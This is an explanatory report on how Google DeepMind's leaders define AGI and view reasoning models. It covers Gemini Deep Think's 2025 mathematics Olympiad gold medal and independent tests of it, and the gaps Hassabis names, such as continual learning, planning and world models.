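# What Google DeepMind's leaders have said about reasoning models and the breakthroughs still needed for AGI

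## The people, their definitions of AGI, and what a reasoning model is

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine with intellectual abilities as broad as a person's, unlike a program that only plays chess or only translates. Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, says it aims to build one. The strongest AI systems today are reasoning models, which are language models that work through intermediate steps before they answer. This report covers whether the laboratory's leaders think such models lead to AGI and what they say is still missing.

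Two of Google DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, have spoken publicly about AGI for years. Both think it is near but not yet here. Their other statements are easy to misread, partly because the two men often mean different things by AGI.

### Hassabis and Legg

Hassabis was a chess prodigy, then a video game developer, then a neuroscientist. In a conversation at Stanford that McDowell (2026) published, he recalled that DeepMind's business plan in 2010 was first to solve intelligence, by which he meant building AGI, and then to use it to solve everything else. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry for AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. By then Google had combined DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI laboratory, to form Google DeepMind, which he ran as chief executive until 5 August 2026.

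On that day, Pichai and Hassabis (2026) announced a reorganisation in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Hassabis became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and he still leads Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously the laboratory's chief technology officer, took over daily operations and the development of the Gemini models. He reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as a senior vice president and does not hold the title of chief executive of Google DeepMind, according to Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*.

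Hassabis explained the move in a memo to staff, which Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* quoted. He felt that AGI was "close at hand" and wanted room "to focus on the big picture". Nolan gave a less flattering background, noting that Gemini 3.5 Pro was months behind its planned June launch, that Noam Shazeer, a co-lead of Gemini, had left for OpenAI, and that John Jumper, who shared the Nobel with Hassabis, had gone to Anthropic. Both accounts may be true. The date matters when reading Hassabis's forecasts, because since August 2026 he has made them as a very well-informed chair rather than as the person in charge of what the laboratory builds.

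Legg is the laboratory's chief AGI scientist. He helped coin the term AGI and wrote his doctoral thesis on how to define and measure machine intelligence. Since September 2026 he has also been managing editor of the DeepMind Institute, a platform for essays on AGI and society (Curi, 2026, *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI*). Its other two directors are Hassabis and James Manyika, a Google senior vice president. A disclaimer on the institute's site warns readers not to take its essays as Google's official view.

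DeepMind's leaders see models and results before outsiders do, which gives their statements authority, but they also have an interest in how people receive those statements. Hassabis told the Stanford audience that the race between AI companies is "pretty life or death for them", and he suspected ulterior motives, such as raising money, behind some of the industry's messaging. Google is in the same race. Predicting that AGI is close helps any laboratory to recruit and to justify its spending, and saying that AGI still needs breakthroughs suits a laboratory whose strength is research. These interests don't make the statements false, but they are a reason to give more weight to a named weakness or a proposed test, which others can check, than to a general feeling that AGI is close.

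### What they mean by AGI

Legg suggested the term "AGI" to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who wanted a name for the old dream of a machine that can learn, reason, do mathematics and write poetry. Legg recalled in Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), a podcast interview with the mathematician Hannah Fry, that he had meant it as the name of a field of study. People online soon began to ask when AGI would arrive, a question that requires a definition, and Legg conceded that it was perhaps a mistake not to have given one.

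He did have a mathematical candidate. His thesis work scored an agent π by how well it performs across all computable environments μ:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that generates the environment, so simple environments count for more. Legg discussed the measure's weaknesses with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (Patel, in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*). No algorithm can compute K. Its value also depends on the reference machine (roughly, the programming language) used to measure program length, so changing the machine changes the weights of the environments. The mathematics doesn't determine which machine to use. Legg dealt with this by using human intelligence, in the environment humans live in, as the standard.

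This led him to a scale with three levels, which he described to Fry. Constantin (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute to debate AGI* that the institute's launch essay, signed by Hassabis, Legg and Manyika, defines AGI by a single threshold. Google (2025) used a third wording in a company announcement.

| Term | What the system must be able to do | Where the wording comes from |
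|---|---|---|
| Minimal AGI | The cognitive things that people can typically do | Legg, on the Google DeepMind podcast |
| Full AGI | The full spectrum of human cognition, including feats such as new theories in physics or great symphonies | Legg, same interview |
| Artificial superintelligence | General ability far beyond what humans can reach; Legg has found no definition without serious problems | Legg, same interview |
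| AGI | All the cognitive capabilities of the human brain | Launch essay, in Constantin |
| AGI | At least what humans can do "at most cognitive tasks" | Google |

Hassabis's standard for AGI is the one in the launch essay. Reports of his interviews sometimes give a looser one. In *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, Kanchwala paraphrased him as meaning human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. But in the same interview, Hassabis proposed an "Einstein test", which requires discovery at the level of a genius and so fits the stricter standard.

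Minimal AGI is harder to reach than it sounds, because Legg allows no gaps. He would first test a system on perhaps thousands of tasks for which typical human performance is known, and the system would fail if it fell short on any one of them. If it passed, a team of people with full access to its internals would have a month or two to find an ordinary cognitive task it couldn't do. Legg would say that minimal AGI had been reached, for practical purposes, only if they found none. Google's "most cognitive tasks" is the least demanding standard in the table, since a system could meet it and still fail at many everyday tasks.

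Suppose a system can learn an office job over several months, pick up a newly invented card game, and judge from a photograph which of two cars is really bigger, all as reliably as an ordinary adult. If the hostile testers found no failures, Legg would call this minimal AGI. Suppose also that, when asked for the successor to quantum theory, the system can only rearrange existing physics. It would still meet Legg's lower threshold because, as he said to Fry, the typical person isn't going to be a Mozart or an Einstein either. But it would fail Hassabis's definition, because some human brains have produced new physics and the system can't.

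So a date from Legg for minimal AGI and a date from Hassabis for AGI refer to different events, and could be years apart without the two men disagreeing. When Legg questions people whose timelines differ from his, he often finds that they define AGI differently and that he agrees with what they expect to happen.

The same confusion surfaced in September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither gave a definition or a test. Legg told the Financial Times that such a declaration was premature. This follows from his test, because failing at a single basic task is enough to fail it. He and his co-directors had just written in the launch essay that current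 systems still fail at some basic tasks, though they expected those gaps "to be closed soon".

### From language model to reasoning model

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers first train it on a huge body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. At each position in the text, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that came next. Training minimises the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over trillions of tokens. To answer a question, the software draws a token from the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

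A model with only this training tends to go straight to an answer, and it spends about as much computation on each token of a hard answer as of an easy one. Legg told Patel, when GPT-4 was still the standard of comparison, that such a model is "blurting out the first thing". He likened this to System 1, psychologist Daniel Kahneman's term for fast, intuitive thought, and said that AI also needed a System 2, which reasons step by step. He was talking about ethical decisions, but the same problem arises in arithmetic. A model that must produce 47 × 86 in one go may well get it wrong. If it first writes out 47 × 80 = 3,760 and 47 × 6 = 282, it only has to add the two results, because everything it has written becomes input for what it writes next.

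Language models could do some of this when people asked them to show their working. Reasoning models do it much better because developers add a second kind of training, reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system towards whatever earns a reward when it attempts a task. The recipes differ between laboratories, but the core is simple. For example, a model writes sixteen worked solutions to a mathematics problem with a known answer. A program checks the final answers and gives 1 for a correct one and 0 for a wrong one. If four are correct, the average reward is 0.25, so each correct solution is 0.75 above the average and each wrong one is 0.25 below it. Training then makes the tokens of the correct solutions more probable, and those of the wrong ones less so, in proportion to these differences. After many thousands of problems, the model commonly shows useful habits that nobody programmed,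 such as checking a result or abandoning a dead end.

The order of the two kinds of training matters. If all sixteen attempts fail, every difference from the average is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. DeepMind had a similar problem with one of its first projects, a system that learned Atari games from the pixels on the screen. Hassabis recalled at Stanford that for months the system could not win a single point at Pong, and he began to wonder whether the company was ten or twenty years too early. Then the system won a point, and soon it was winning whole games. He said that once you have a foothold, you can usually climb from there. Next-token training gives a reasoning model that foothold, because the model can already solve some of the problems before it receives any reward.

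This kind of reinforcement learning is limited to tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics problems with a definite answer or computer code that has to pass tests. Essays and business plans do not qualify. The program also checks only the final answer, so a lucky guess after bad reasoning gets the same reward as a correct answer reached by sound reasoning.

The remaining ingredient is test-time compute, the computation a model uses while answering. A reasoning model can use more of it by writing a longer chain of steps, or by making several attempts at once and choosing among them, as Gemini Deep Think does. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.3 and ten attempts, the chance is 97%. Real gains are smaller because attempts by the same model tend to fail on the same problems,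 and because the system still has to pick out the correct answer.

GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles without instructions, show how much the intermediate work can matter. AGI Society reported that the model scored 62.7% in the organisers' standard set-up and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) counts four separate drivers of AI progress: pretraining (the next-token stage), reinforcement learning, test-time compute, and the software that turns models into agents. Todd finds that all four have kept working so far.

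Extra computation at test time does not change the model's weights, however, so the model can work on a problem for hours and carry nothing over to the next one unless someone stores the text and feeds it back in. Lasting learning from experience is a separate problem, which Hassabis said in an interview at Davos "has not been cracked yet" (Kantrowitz, in *Inside Google DeepMind's AI Strategy*).

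### AlphaGo as a forerunner

Much of this was familiar to DeepMind's founders. Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, combined rules of thumb written by experts with a brute-force search through possible moves. Hassabis explained at Stanford that this approach never worked for Go because every piece is worth the same and even the best players rely on patterns and intuition. AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, instead used neural networks that learned to judge which moves looked promising and which positions looked like wins. It then searched through the consequences of the promising moves. Hassabis has described AlphaFold as applying the same idea to proteins, with a learned model narrowing a space of possibilities far too large to search blindly.

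Legg told Patel that AlphaGo's most famous move, Move 37, did not come from the human games in its data. AlphaGo rated the move unlikely but plausible, then found through search that it was very good. More generally, Legg said that the language models of the time mimicked and blended what people had written, and that he did not expect systems to go truly beyond their training data without powerful search.

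Legg did not think, though, that language models were a detour. His argument goes back to AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's theoretical design for a perfectly general agent, which combines an ideal sequence predictor with search and a reward signal. No computer can run AIXI, but Legg said it suggests that anyone with an extremely good sequence predictor has "solved a lot of the problem already". A reasoning model has roughly the same parts. Next-token training supplies the predictor, reinforcement learning supplies the reward, and test-time compute supplies something like the search. Hassabis had expected the parts to come in a different order. He said at Stanford that the one scientific surprise of the past fifteen years was how far a system could get with language from the internet alone, without first having to act in the world or in a simulation.

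Reasoning models resemble AlphaGo only in part. AlphaGo's search was a separate procedure that kept a tree of positions and decided which branches to extend. A reasoning model does much of its exploring in the text it writes, and it may or may not return to an option it dropped. Go also has exact rules and a winner that a program can determine. Mathematics and programming come close to that, which is probably why reasoning models improved so quickly in those fields. But a new theory of physics, the sort of achievement that separates full AGI from minimal AGI, may take years to test by experiment.

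## Gemini Deep Think and the 2025 mathematics gold medal

Gemini Deep Think is a mode of Google's Gemini models for hard problems that works for longer and explores several solutions at once. In July 2025 an advanced version reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the most prestigious mathematics competition for school students. According to The Decoder, the mathematician Terence Tao had doubted a month earlier that a language model could solve Olympiad problems in real time. For Google DeepMind, the contest tested whether a general language model could do what had previously required specialised mathematical software.

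### What Deep Think adds to Gemini

An ordinary reasoning model writes a single chain of steps and then answers. Deep Think adds parallel thinking, which means that it explores several possible solutions at the same time and can combine them before it answers, according to the announcement of the Olympiad result, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025). Jack Rae, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, described parallel chains of thought "that can integrate with each other". *What to know about Gemini 2.5 Deep Think* (TechTalks, 2025), which quotes Rae, gives the example that the model might attempt a proof by contradiction while it also tries Rolle's theorem and Newton's inequalities. If one attempt produces a useful inequality but no complete proof, the model can use the inequality in another.

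A model doesn't automatically make good use of extra time, so Google also changed the training. It used new reinforcement learning techniques and more data on multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and theorem-proving. Proofs, unlike numerical answers, are hard for a program to mark, but AlphaProof, an earlier Google DeepMind system, writes them in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. AlphaProof was probably one source of the training material. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* reports that a Google representative said the system generated training data for Deep Think.

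For the Olympiad, Google also gave the model a curated collection of high-quality solutions to mathematics problems and added "general hints and tips" on how to approach Olympiad problems to its instructions. Luong and Lockhart did not say whether the model could look up the solutions during the contest or had only trained on them. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) lists the collection under training data, which suggests that the model had only trained on them. The medal was therefore won by a system prepared for this particular kind of exam, though this was not cheating, since human contestants also study old solutions and learn tricks from their coaches.

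TechTalks complained that Google gave no details on the new reinforcement learning algorithm, which TechTalks took to be the key component. In the announcement, Luong and Lockhart didn't say how many solutions the model explored in parallel, how much computation it used or what the hints were. They also didn't explain how the system decides which candidate solution to submit, and that decision determines how much parallel thinking can help. The Decoder wrote that Google DeepMind had not said whether the approach would carry over to other scientific fields.

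### Why many attempts need a good check

If a model proves a certain kind of theorem on 30% of its attempts, eight independent attempts contain at least one correct proof 94% of the time (1 − 0.7⁸). But a contestant hands in only one proof. If the system can't tell a good proof from a bad one and picks at random, the proof it hands in is correct 30% of the time, the same as if it had made a single attempt.

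Now suppose the system checks its own proofs, accepting 90% of the correct ones and 20% of the faulty ones. An attempt is correct and accepted with probability 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, and faulty but accepted with probability 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. An accepted proof is therefore correct with probability 0.27/0.41, or about 66%. Eight attempts nearly always produce at least one accepted proof, so a system that submits one of these at random succeeds about 65% of the time, more than double the single-attempt rate. A thousand attempts would raise this only to 66%, because accepted faulty proofs increase in proportion to accepted correct ones, so the system needs a more accurate check to do better.

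When a question has a short answer, a system can make many attempts and choose the most common answer, though this fails when most attempts make the same mistake. The method is harder to apply to proofs, since two correct proofs of one theorem may have little in common. Systems such as AlphaProof avoid this problem by writing proofs in Lean, which rejects every faulty proof, so one correct proof is enough even if thousands of other attempts fail. Deep Think wrote its Olympiad proofs in ordinary language, for which no such checker exists.

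### The 2025 result

The IMO sets six problems in algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory, each worth seven points, over two sessions of four and a half hours. Contestants have to write complete proofs. Deep Think solved five problems perfectly and scored nothing on problem 6, which was by far the hardest, for a total of 35 points out of 42. It worked directly from the official problem statements, and Luong and Lockhart reported that it kept to the students' time limit.

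IMO coordinators marked the proofs by the criteria they use for students. Gregor Dolinar, the IMO's president, called them "astonishing in many respects" and said that the graders found most of them easy to follow. Luong and Lockhart noted that the review covered only the proofs, not the system or the process behind them, so the public must rely on Google's account of how the model produced them.

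Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reported that 67 of the 630 students won gold medals. Deep Think scored 35, exactly the gold threshold that year, and one point fewer would have meant silver. VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind makes AI history with gold medal win* incorrectly described the score as comfortably above the threshold.

That narrow margin mattered in a quarrel with OpenAI, which had announced the same score two days before Google. OpenAI's model also solved problems 1 to 5 and missed problem 6, in two sessions of four and a half hours without internet or other tools. But OpenAI had not entered the official process and relied on its own evaluation. According to Maginative's *Gemini with Deep Think achieves gold at International Math Olympiad*, Thang Luong, who led the technical work at Google DeepMind, argued that nobody could claim a medal without marking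 by the IMO's official guideline. Luong had an interest in saying so, but both scores were on the gold threshold, so slightly stricter marking could have reduced either to silver.

In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and a companion system for geometry, AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points, the silver-medal standard. Experts first had to translate the problems into formal languages such as Lean, and the computation took two to three days. According to Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents*, the systems solved one problem within minutes and needed up to three days for others. The 2025 system no longer needed experts to translate the problems or days of computation.

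Google DeepMind's leaders emphasized this change more than the score. Hassabis wrote on X that the model had operated "end-to-end in natural language" and within the time limit. Luong and Lockhart saw the result as a sign that Google was getting closer to AI that can solve more advanced mathematics, and they placed such work "on the path to AGI". They also wrote that "we are still only at the start of AI's potential to contribute to mathematics". They thought the most useful future systems would combine ordinary language with formal proof. This combination would help when a model makes repeated attempts at a problem, because a formal language provides a reliable check that ordinary language lacks.

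### How much the medal showed

On 1 August 2025, eleven days after the announcement, Google released Deep Think to subscribers of its most expensive AI plan. Logan Kilpatrick of Google first described it as the model that had won the gold medal, then corrected himself and called it a variation that was "faster and more optimized for daily use" (Willison, 2025). Google gave the full version to a group of mathematicians. The two versions scored differently on the 2025 problems.

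| System | Score on IMO 2025 | How the score came about |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Think, competition version | 83% (35 points, gold) | Official marking by IMO coordinators |
| OpenAI's experimental model | 83% (35 points) | OpenAI's own evaluation |
| Deep Think, subscriber version | 60.7% (bronze) | Google's evaluation, single attempts |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.6% (no medal) | MathArena, best of 32 attempts |
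| Grok 4 | 21.4% (no medal) | MathArena, with a custom prompt |
| OpenAI o3 | 16.7% (no medal) | MathArena, best of 32 attempts |

MathArena, an independent project that tests language models on new competition problems, ran the outside test closest to Google's claim. It tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, the standard Gemini model at the time, which earned less than a third of the points even with 32 attempts per problem and only the best one marked. The subscriber version of Deep Think scored nearly twice as much with one attempt, so the extra thinking and training clearly helped. It still scored about ten points less than the competition version that won the gold medal, which almost nobody could use in the summer of 2025.

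Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, doubted that the 2025 problems could show much. Five were easy or medium by Olympiad standards and the sixth was extremely hard, so hardly any were the right difficulty to distinguish a good system from a very good one. Every model with a gold-level score got full marks on the first five and nothing on the sixth.

Epoch AI gave the subscriber version of Gemini Deep Think two harder problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. It failed all ten attempts at each problem. Both problems were published before its training data ends, so it may have seen the solutions, which makes the failures stronger evidence of its limits. Google commissioned the study, but Epoch AI kept editorial control.

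In one of the problems, a snail called Turbo has to cross a board of 2,024 rows and 2,023 columns with monsters hidden in 2,022 of the cells. A monster sends the snail back to the start, but the snail remembers where the monster was. The task is to find how many attempts the snail needs to be certain of getting across, and the answer is three. Deep Think gave this answer four times out of ten, but its reasoning was wrong each time. It sent the snail down two neighbouring columns and then argued that some third attempt must succeed, without saying which. Four other times it answered 2,022. A vote among the ten answers would have ended in a tie, and a program that checked only the final answer would have accepted four invalid proofs.

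The other problem, about an unusual kind of function, was the hardest that AlphaProof had solved in 2024, using a formal language and days of computation. Deep Think gave the wrong value in nine of ten attempts. Once it found an example that pointed to the right value, but it then invented a result to complete the proof. The comparison with AlphaProof isn't quite fair to Google's best work, because Epoch AI did not have access to the version of Deep Think used in the competition.

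Two mathematicians hired by Epoch AI had a more favourable impression of Deep Think as a research assistant. Dan Romik was impressed that it caught a logical error in his graduate textbook, though he thought it lacked "the originality and deep reasoning capabilities of a good human mathematician". Paata Ivanisvili found that it quickly identified the real difficulty in an argument, but in six of his eight test cases it cited works that did not exist or did not contain the results it attributed to them.

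### From contests to research

Lin and Cheng (2025) announced in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* that another advanced version had reached gold-medal level in September 2025 at the world finals of the main programming contest for university students. Breuer (2025) wrote in *Gemini achieved gold-medal performance at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* that it solved one optimisation problem that no university team solved. Subscribers again had only a "lightweight version".

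Research differs from competition mathematics because nobody knows beforehand whether a problem has a solution, and a problem may depend on results scattered across a large literature. *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think* (Luong and Mirrokni, 2026) describes Aletheia, a research agent that Google built around Deep Think. A generator proposes a solution, and a verifier uses natural language to check it for flaws. If the verifier finds none, Aletheia outputs the solution. If it finds minor flaws, a third component revises the solution and returns it to the verifier. If it finds a fatal flaw, the generator starts again. Aletheia can also report that it has failed to solve a problem, which saved the researchers time, and it searches the web to avoid false citations.

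The design addresses the weakness in the Turbo attempts, where nothing stopped a bad proof with a correct answer, and it seems to work. On the advanced part of IMO-ProofBench, a set of Olympiad-level proof problems, Wizwand's *Mathematical Proof on IMO-ProofBench* lists 91.9% for Aletheia, 76.7% for Gemini 3 Deep Think and 30% for Gemini 3 Pro, the standard model. The version that won the 2025 medal scored 65.7%, well below its 83% at the Olympiad, which supports Epoch AI's view that the 2025 problems happened to suit such systems. Luong and Mirrokni reported that a January 2026 version of Deep Think reached about 90% with much more computation, but that Aletheia did slightly better with less. On doctoral-level exercises, Aletheia scored only about 46% and Deep Think alone about 38%.

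The researchers also tried Aletheia on 700 open problems from a database of conjectures by the mathematician Paul Erdős. It solved four questions listed as open by itself. Google's own scale of mathematical significance runs from level 0 to level 4, and the team placed three of these solutions at level 0 and one at level 1, both below "publishable quality". A paper on certain constants in arithmetic geometry, which AI generated without human intervention, ranked at level 2. The team claimed no results at level 3, a "major advance", or level 4, a "landmark breakthrough".

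In a second project, experts worked with Deep Think on 18 research problems, mostly in computer science. One involved a 2015 conjecture that, in a data stream, copying an arriving item is always worth less than moving the original. Experts had tried for a decade to prove it, but Deep Think found a counterexample with only three items. Finding such a small counterexample suits a system like Deep Think because it may be hard to find, but people can check it quickly. Throughout the project, people chose the problems, guided the model and verified much of its output, so the results are better evidence of what experts can do with Deep Think than of what it can do alone.

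Some of Google's scores should be read with the same care. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026) reports results on a physics benchmark as "pass@8", which counts a question as solved if any of eight attempts is right. In the worked example, pass@8 gives the 94% score, while someone who asked once would get 30%. For the theory problems of the 2025 chemistry Olympiad, by contrast, Google averaged the score over eight runs, and independent experts confirmed a gold-level performance.

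### The 2026 Olympiad and after

By July 2026 a gold medal was no longer remarkable for an AI system. Chen (2026) reported in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that a model from the Chinese social media company RedNote had solved all six problems at that year's IMO, for a perfect score of 42 points. The model was the lightest of the three in its family. Huawei also announced a perfect score. InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026) noted that only seven of the 666 human contestants had achieved one. The AI companies received the problems after the students had finished, and RedNote said that the rules strictly forbade human help. The American investor Deedy Das gave the problems to four other systems, including models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and reported that each scored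 42 points.

These first reports mentioned Google only for its 2025 medal. Other laboratories still had time to announce results, so Google's absence is not evidence that Deep Think did badly or didn't take part. But a high score would have set it apart much less than in 2025. Cline, a maker of AI coding software, put the cost of a gold-level performance by a DeepSeek model at 12 cents, and found that a small open model could match the median human contestant's 16 points for 23 cents.

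Open research problems have become a harder test than competition problems. Google DeepMind claimed no major advance for Deep Think in February 2026, and by October OpenAI's models had proved decades-old conjectures.

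## What Hassabis says is still missing

Hassabis doesn't accept solving hard mathematics problems, however impressive, as proof of AGI. He expects AGI to include a foundation model (a large general-purpose model such as Gemini), but says these models lack several abilities and that one or two big ideas may still be missing.

### "One or two" breakthroughs

Hassabis made the claim most fully at Davos in January 2026, when he told Kantrowitz that "maybe we need one or two more big breakthroughs". He said scaling up existing techniques might be enough, but if pushed he would bet against it. He was certain that AGI would need large foundation models, and he disagreed with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who considers them a dead end. Hassabis sees the only debate as whether they are "a key component or the only component".

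Hassabis is certain that scaling is necessary and suspects that it isn't sufficient, though that suspicion weakened within months. In Y Combinator's interview *Demis Hassabis* (29 April 2026), he put the odds that any big idea was missing at "about 50-50", and he didn't think there were more than two.

Hassabis and Manyika (2026), in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*, use transformers and deep reinforcement learning as the standard for a breakthrough. The transformer is the network design behind nearly all current language models, and DeepMind used deep reinforcement learning to master Atari games. In December 2025, Hassabis told Axios that AGI needed one or two more advances on the level of the transformer, according to a summary, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis with Axios' Mike Allen*. In a February 2026 conversation at the Indian Institute of Science, he listed the gaps but did not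 say how many breakthroughs were needed (IISc, *FIRESIDE CHAT*, 2026).

| Date and interview | What he named as missing | Further breakthroughs |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Reasoning, hierarchical planning, long-term memory, consistency, invention | No number |
| December 2025, Axios | Continual learning, long-term planning, consistency, invention | One or two |
| January 2026, Kantrowitz | Continual learning, memory, efficient use of context, long-term reasoning and planning, world models, invention | One or two, probably needed |
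| February 2026, IISc | Creativity, continual learning, long-term planning, consistency | No number |
| April 2026, Y Combinator | Continual learning, long-term reasoning, aspects of memory, consistency, invention | None to two, with even odds |

The list has changed little. "Reasoning" became "long-term reasoning" as reasoning models improved, and continual learning moved to the front.

It is less clear whether he still held to the number later in the year. In May, in the Stanford conversation that McDowell published, he said the leading laboratories could see "what extra things are needed", but he didn't list them. In an October interview he shortened his forecast to two to three years, but Kanchwala's report of it doesn't mention missing breakthroughs. 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l'arrivée de l'AGI dès 2028* (2026) lists obstacles, but takes them from the April interview. The shorter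 forecast suggests he thinks the gaps will close sooner, but it doesn't show whether he expects new ideas or scale to close them.

### Learning after training

Hassabis told Kantrowitz that learning is "synonymous with intelligence", but a language model's weights stop changing when its training ends. Developers could address this by continuing to train the model on data from its use, but new training tends to overwrite old knowledge, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

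A network with two weights shows why. Suppose it computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and has learned weights of (2, 0), which correctly give 2 for the input (1, 0). It then has to learn that (1, 1) should give 4, but it currently gives 2. Both weights affect this answer equally, so training raises them equally, to (3, 1). The network now gives the right answer for (1, 1), but it gives 3 instead of 2 for (1, 0). Weights of (2, 2) would have been right for both inputs, but the new example alone doesn't favor them over (3, 1).

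In a large model, each weight contributes to many facts and skills. A small training step on new material changes the error on old material by roughly −η(g_old · g_new), where η is the step size and g_old and g_new are the gradients of the error on the old and new material. Each gradient points in the direction in which its error rises fastest. When the dot product of the two gradients is negative, the error on the old material grows.

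The small network does settle at (2, 2) if training alternates between the old example and the new one, a method called replay. Hassabis studied replay in the brain for his doctorate, and told Y Combinator that the brain replays important episodes during sleep. DeepMind borrowed the idea for its Atari program in 2013. But a model trained on trillions of tokens can't replay all of them every time it learns something, so someone has to decide which ones it should replay.

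Developers currently put the information a model needs to remember into its context window, which is what it can process at one time, and mostly don't update its weights. Hassabis agreed with his interviewer that this was "duct tape". He described the window as a kind of working memory, which in people holds about seven digits, and said developers put everything into it, including things that are unimportant or wrong. A million tokens holds only about 20 minutes of live video. Video of a month of sixteen-hour days would take 1.4 billion tokens, and the model would still have to find the relevant moment among them.

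External memory avoids the size limit by storing notes outside the model and fetching them when they seem useful. It can work very well. GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles once an adapter kept its earlier reasoning available. But notes are a poor substitute for practice. Someone who reads an excellent violin manual every morning but forgets each day's playing overnight won't become a violinist. Hassabis called the first personalised version of Gemini, which Google released in January 2026, "baby steps". He wanted something that "actually changes the model over time".

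Google researchers have looked for a middle way. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz et al., 2025) treats a network as a set of parts that learn at different speeds. In its design, Hope, some memory modules update often as text comes in and others update rarely, so the fast modules can store new information without immediately changing the slow ones. Hope beat comparable transformers at language modelling, but the models had only around a billion weights, which is tiny by current standards. Nobody has yet shown that the method lets a frontier model learn a job over several months.

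### Jagged intelligence and long tasks

Hassabis uses the phrase "jagged intelligence" for systems that do brilliantly on some hard problems and fail on some easy ones. His usual example is mathematics. A model can reach the gold standard at the Olympiad and still, as he told Manyika, "mess up on elementary math" when someone words the question slightly differently. In an April interview, according to Summify's summary, he also said that a model playing chess may recognise that a move is a blunder, fail to find a better one, and play it anyway.

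Kelly and colleagues (2026) measured the problem in *Humanity's First Exam*, a set of 544 questions that people find easy. They built it from questions that some model had already got wrong. The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When a question counted only if the model answered it and its close variants correctly on repeated tries, those five averaged 86%. Random slips could produce a drop of that size, since a model with 97% accuracy and independent errors would answer all five versions of a question correctly only 86% of the time. But the errors were concentrated in visual perception, which accounted for 73% of them. Extra reasoning helped far less there than on text.

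Hassabis's example is therefore somewhat out of date. The best models of late 2026 seldom fail easy text questions, but they make more mistakes when a question involves pictures.

Even a 1% error rate makes failure likely on a long task. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, makes its errors independently and never corrects one, it has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of completing a 100-step task. At 99.9% reliability per step, the chance is about 90%. An agent that still makes mistakes on 1% of steps can also reach about 90% if it notices and fixes nine out of ten of them.

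This helps explain why agents became good at programming early, since software tests expose many mistakes within seconds. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said on a panel with Hassabis at Davos that some of the company's engineers no longer wrote code and only edited the code its model wrote, according to the World Economic Forum's transcript. Hassabis replied that natural science would take longer, because a chemist may have to run an experiment to check a prediction.

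### Planning and models of the physical world

Hassabis told Kantrowitz that AI systems can make only short plans "over one timescale", while people plan years ahead, for example by spending four years on a degree to have a better job in ten.

Planning takes far less computation when it is done at several timescales. A plan of 20 steps with ten options at each step has 10²⁰ possible versions. If a planner first divides the task into four stages of five steps, it has to compare only 400,000 sequences (4 × 10⁵). Choosing the right stages is hard, and researchers have worked on it since at least the early 1990s. Training is also difficult, because a result that arrives after years gives little information about which of thousands of decisions caused it.

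Agents improved enough in 2026 that Hassabis told the Stanford audience they had become "genuinely useful" and that several things he had expected later had already arrived. There is little evidence on his own example, a ten-year plan, because these agents are too new for anyone to have watched one carry it out.

A planner also has to predict what its actions will do. Hassabis wants AI to have a world model, a learned understanding of how things move and what causes what, so that a robot could imagine many courses of action before choosing one. He sees Veo, Google's video generator, as a beginning. It produces liquids and moving objects that look right to the human eye, though he admits the physics isn't fully accurate. Genie 3 goes further by turning a typed description into a world a user can move around in. In February 2026 he told IISc that such a world stayed coherent for only a minute,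 and that he expected to extend this over the next four to five years.

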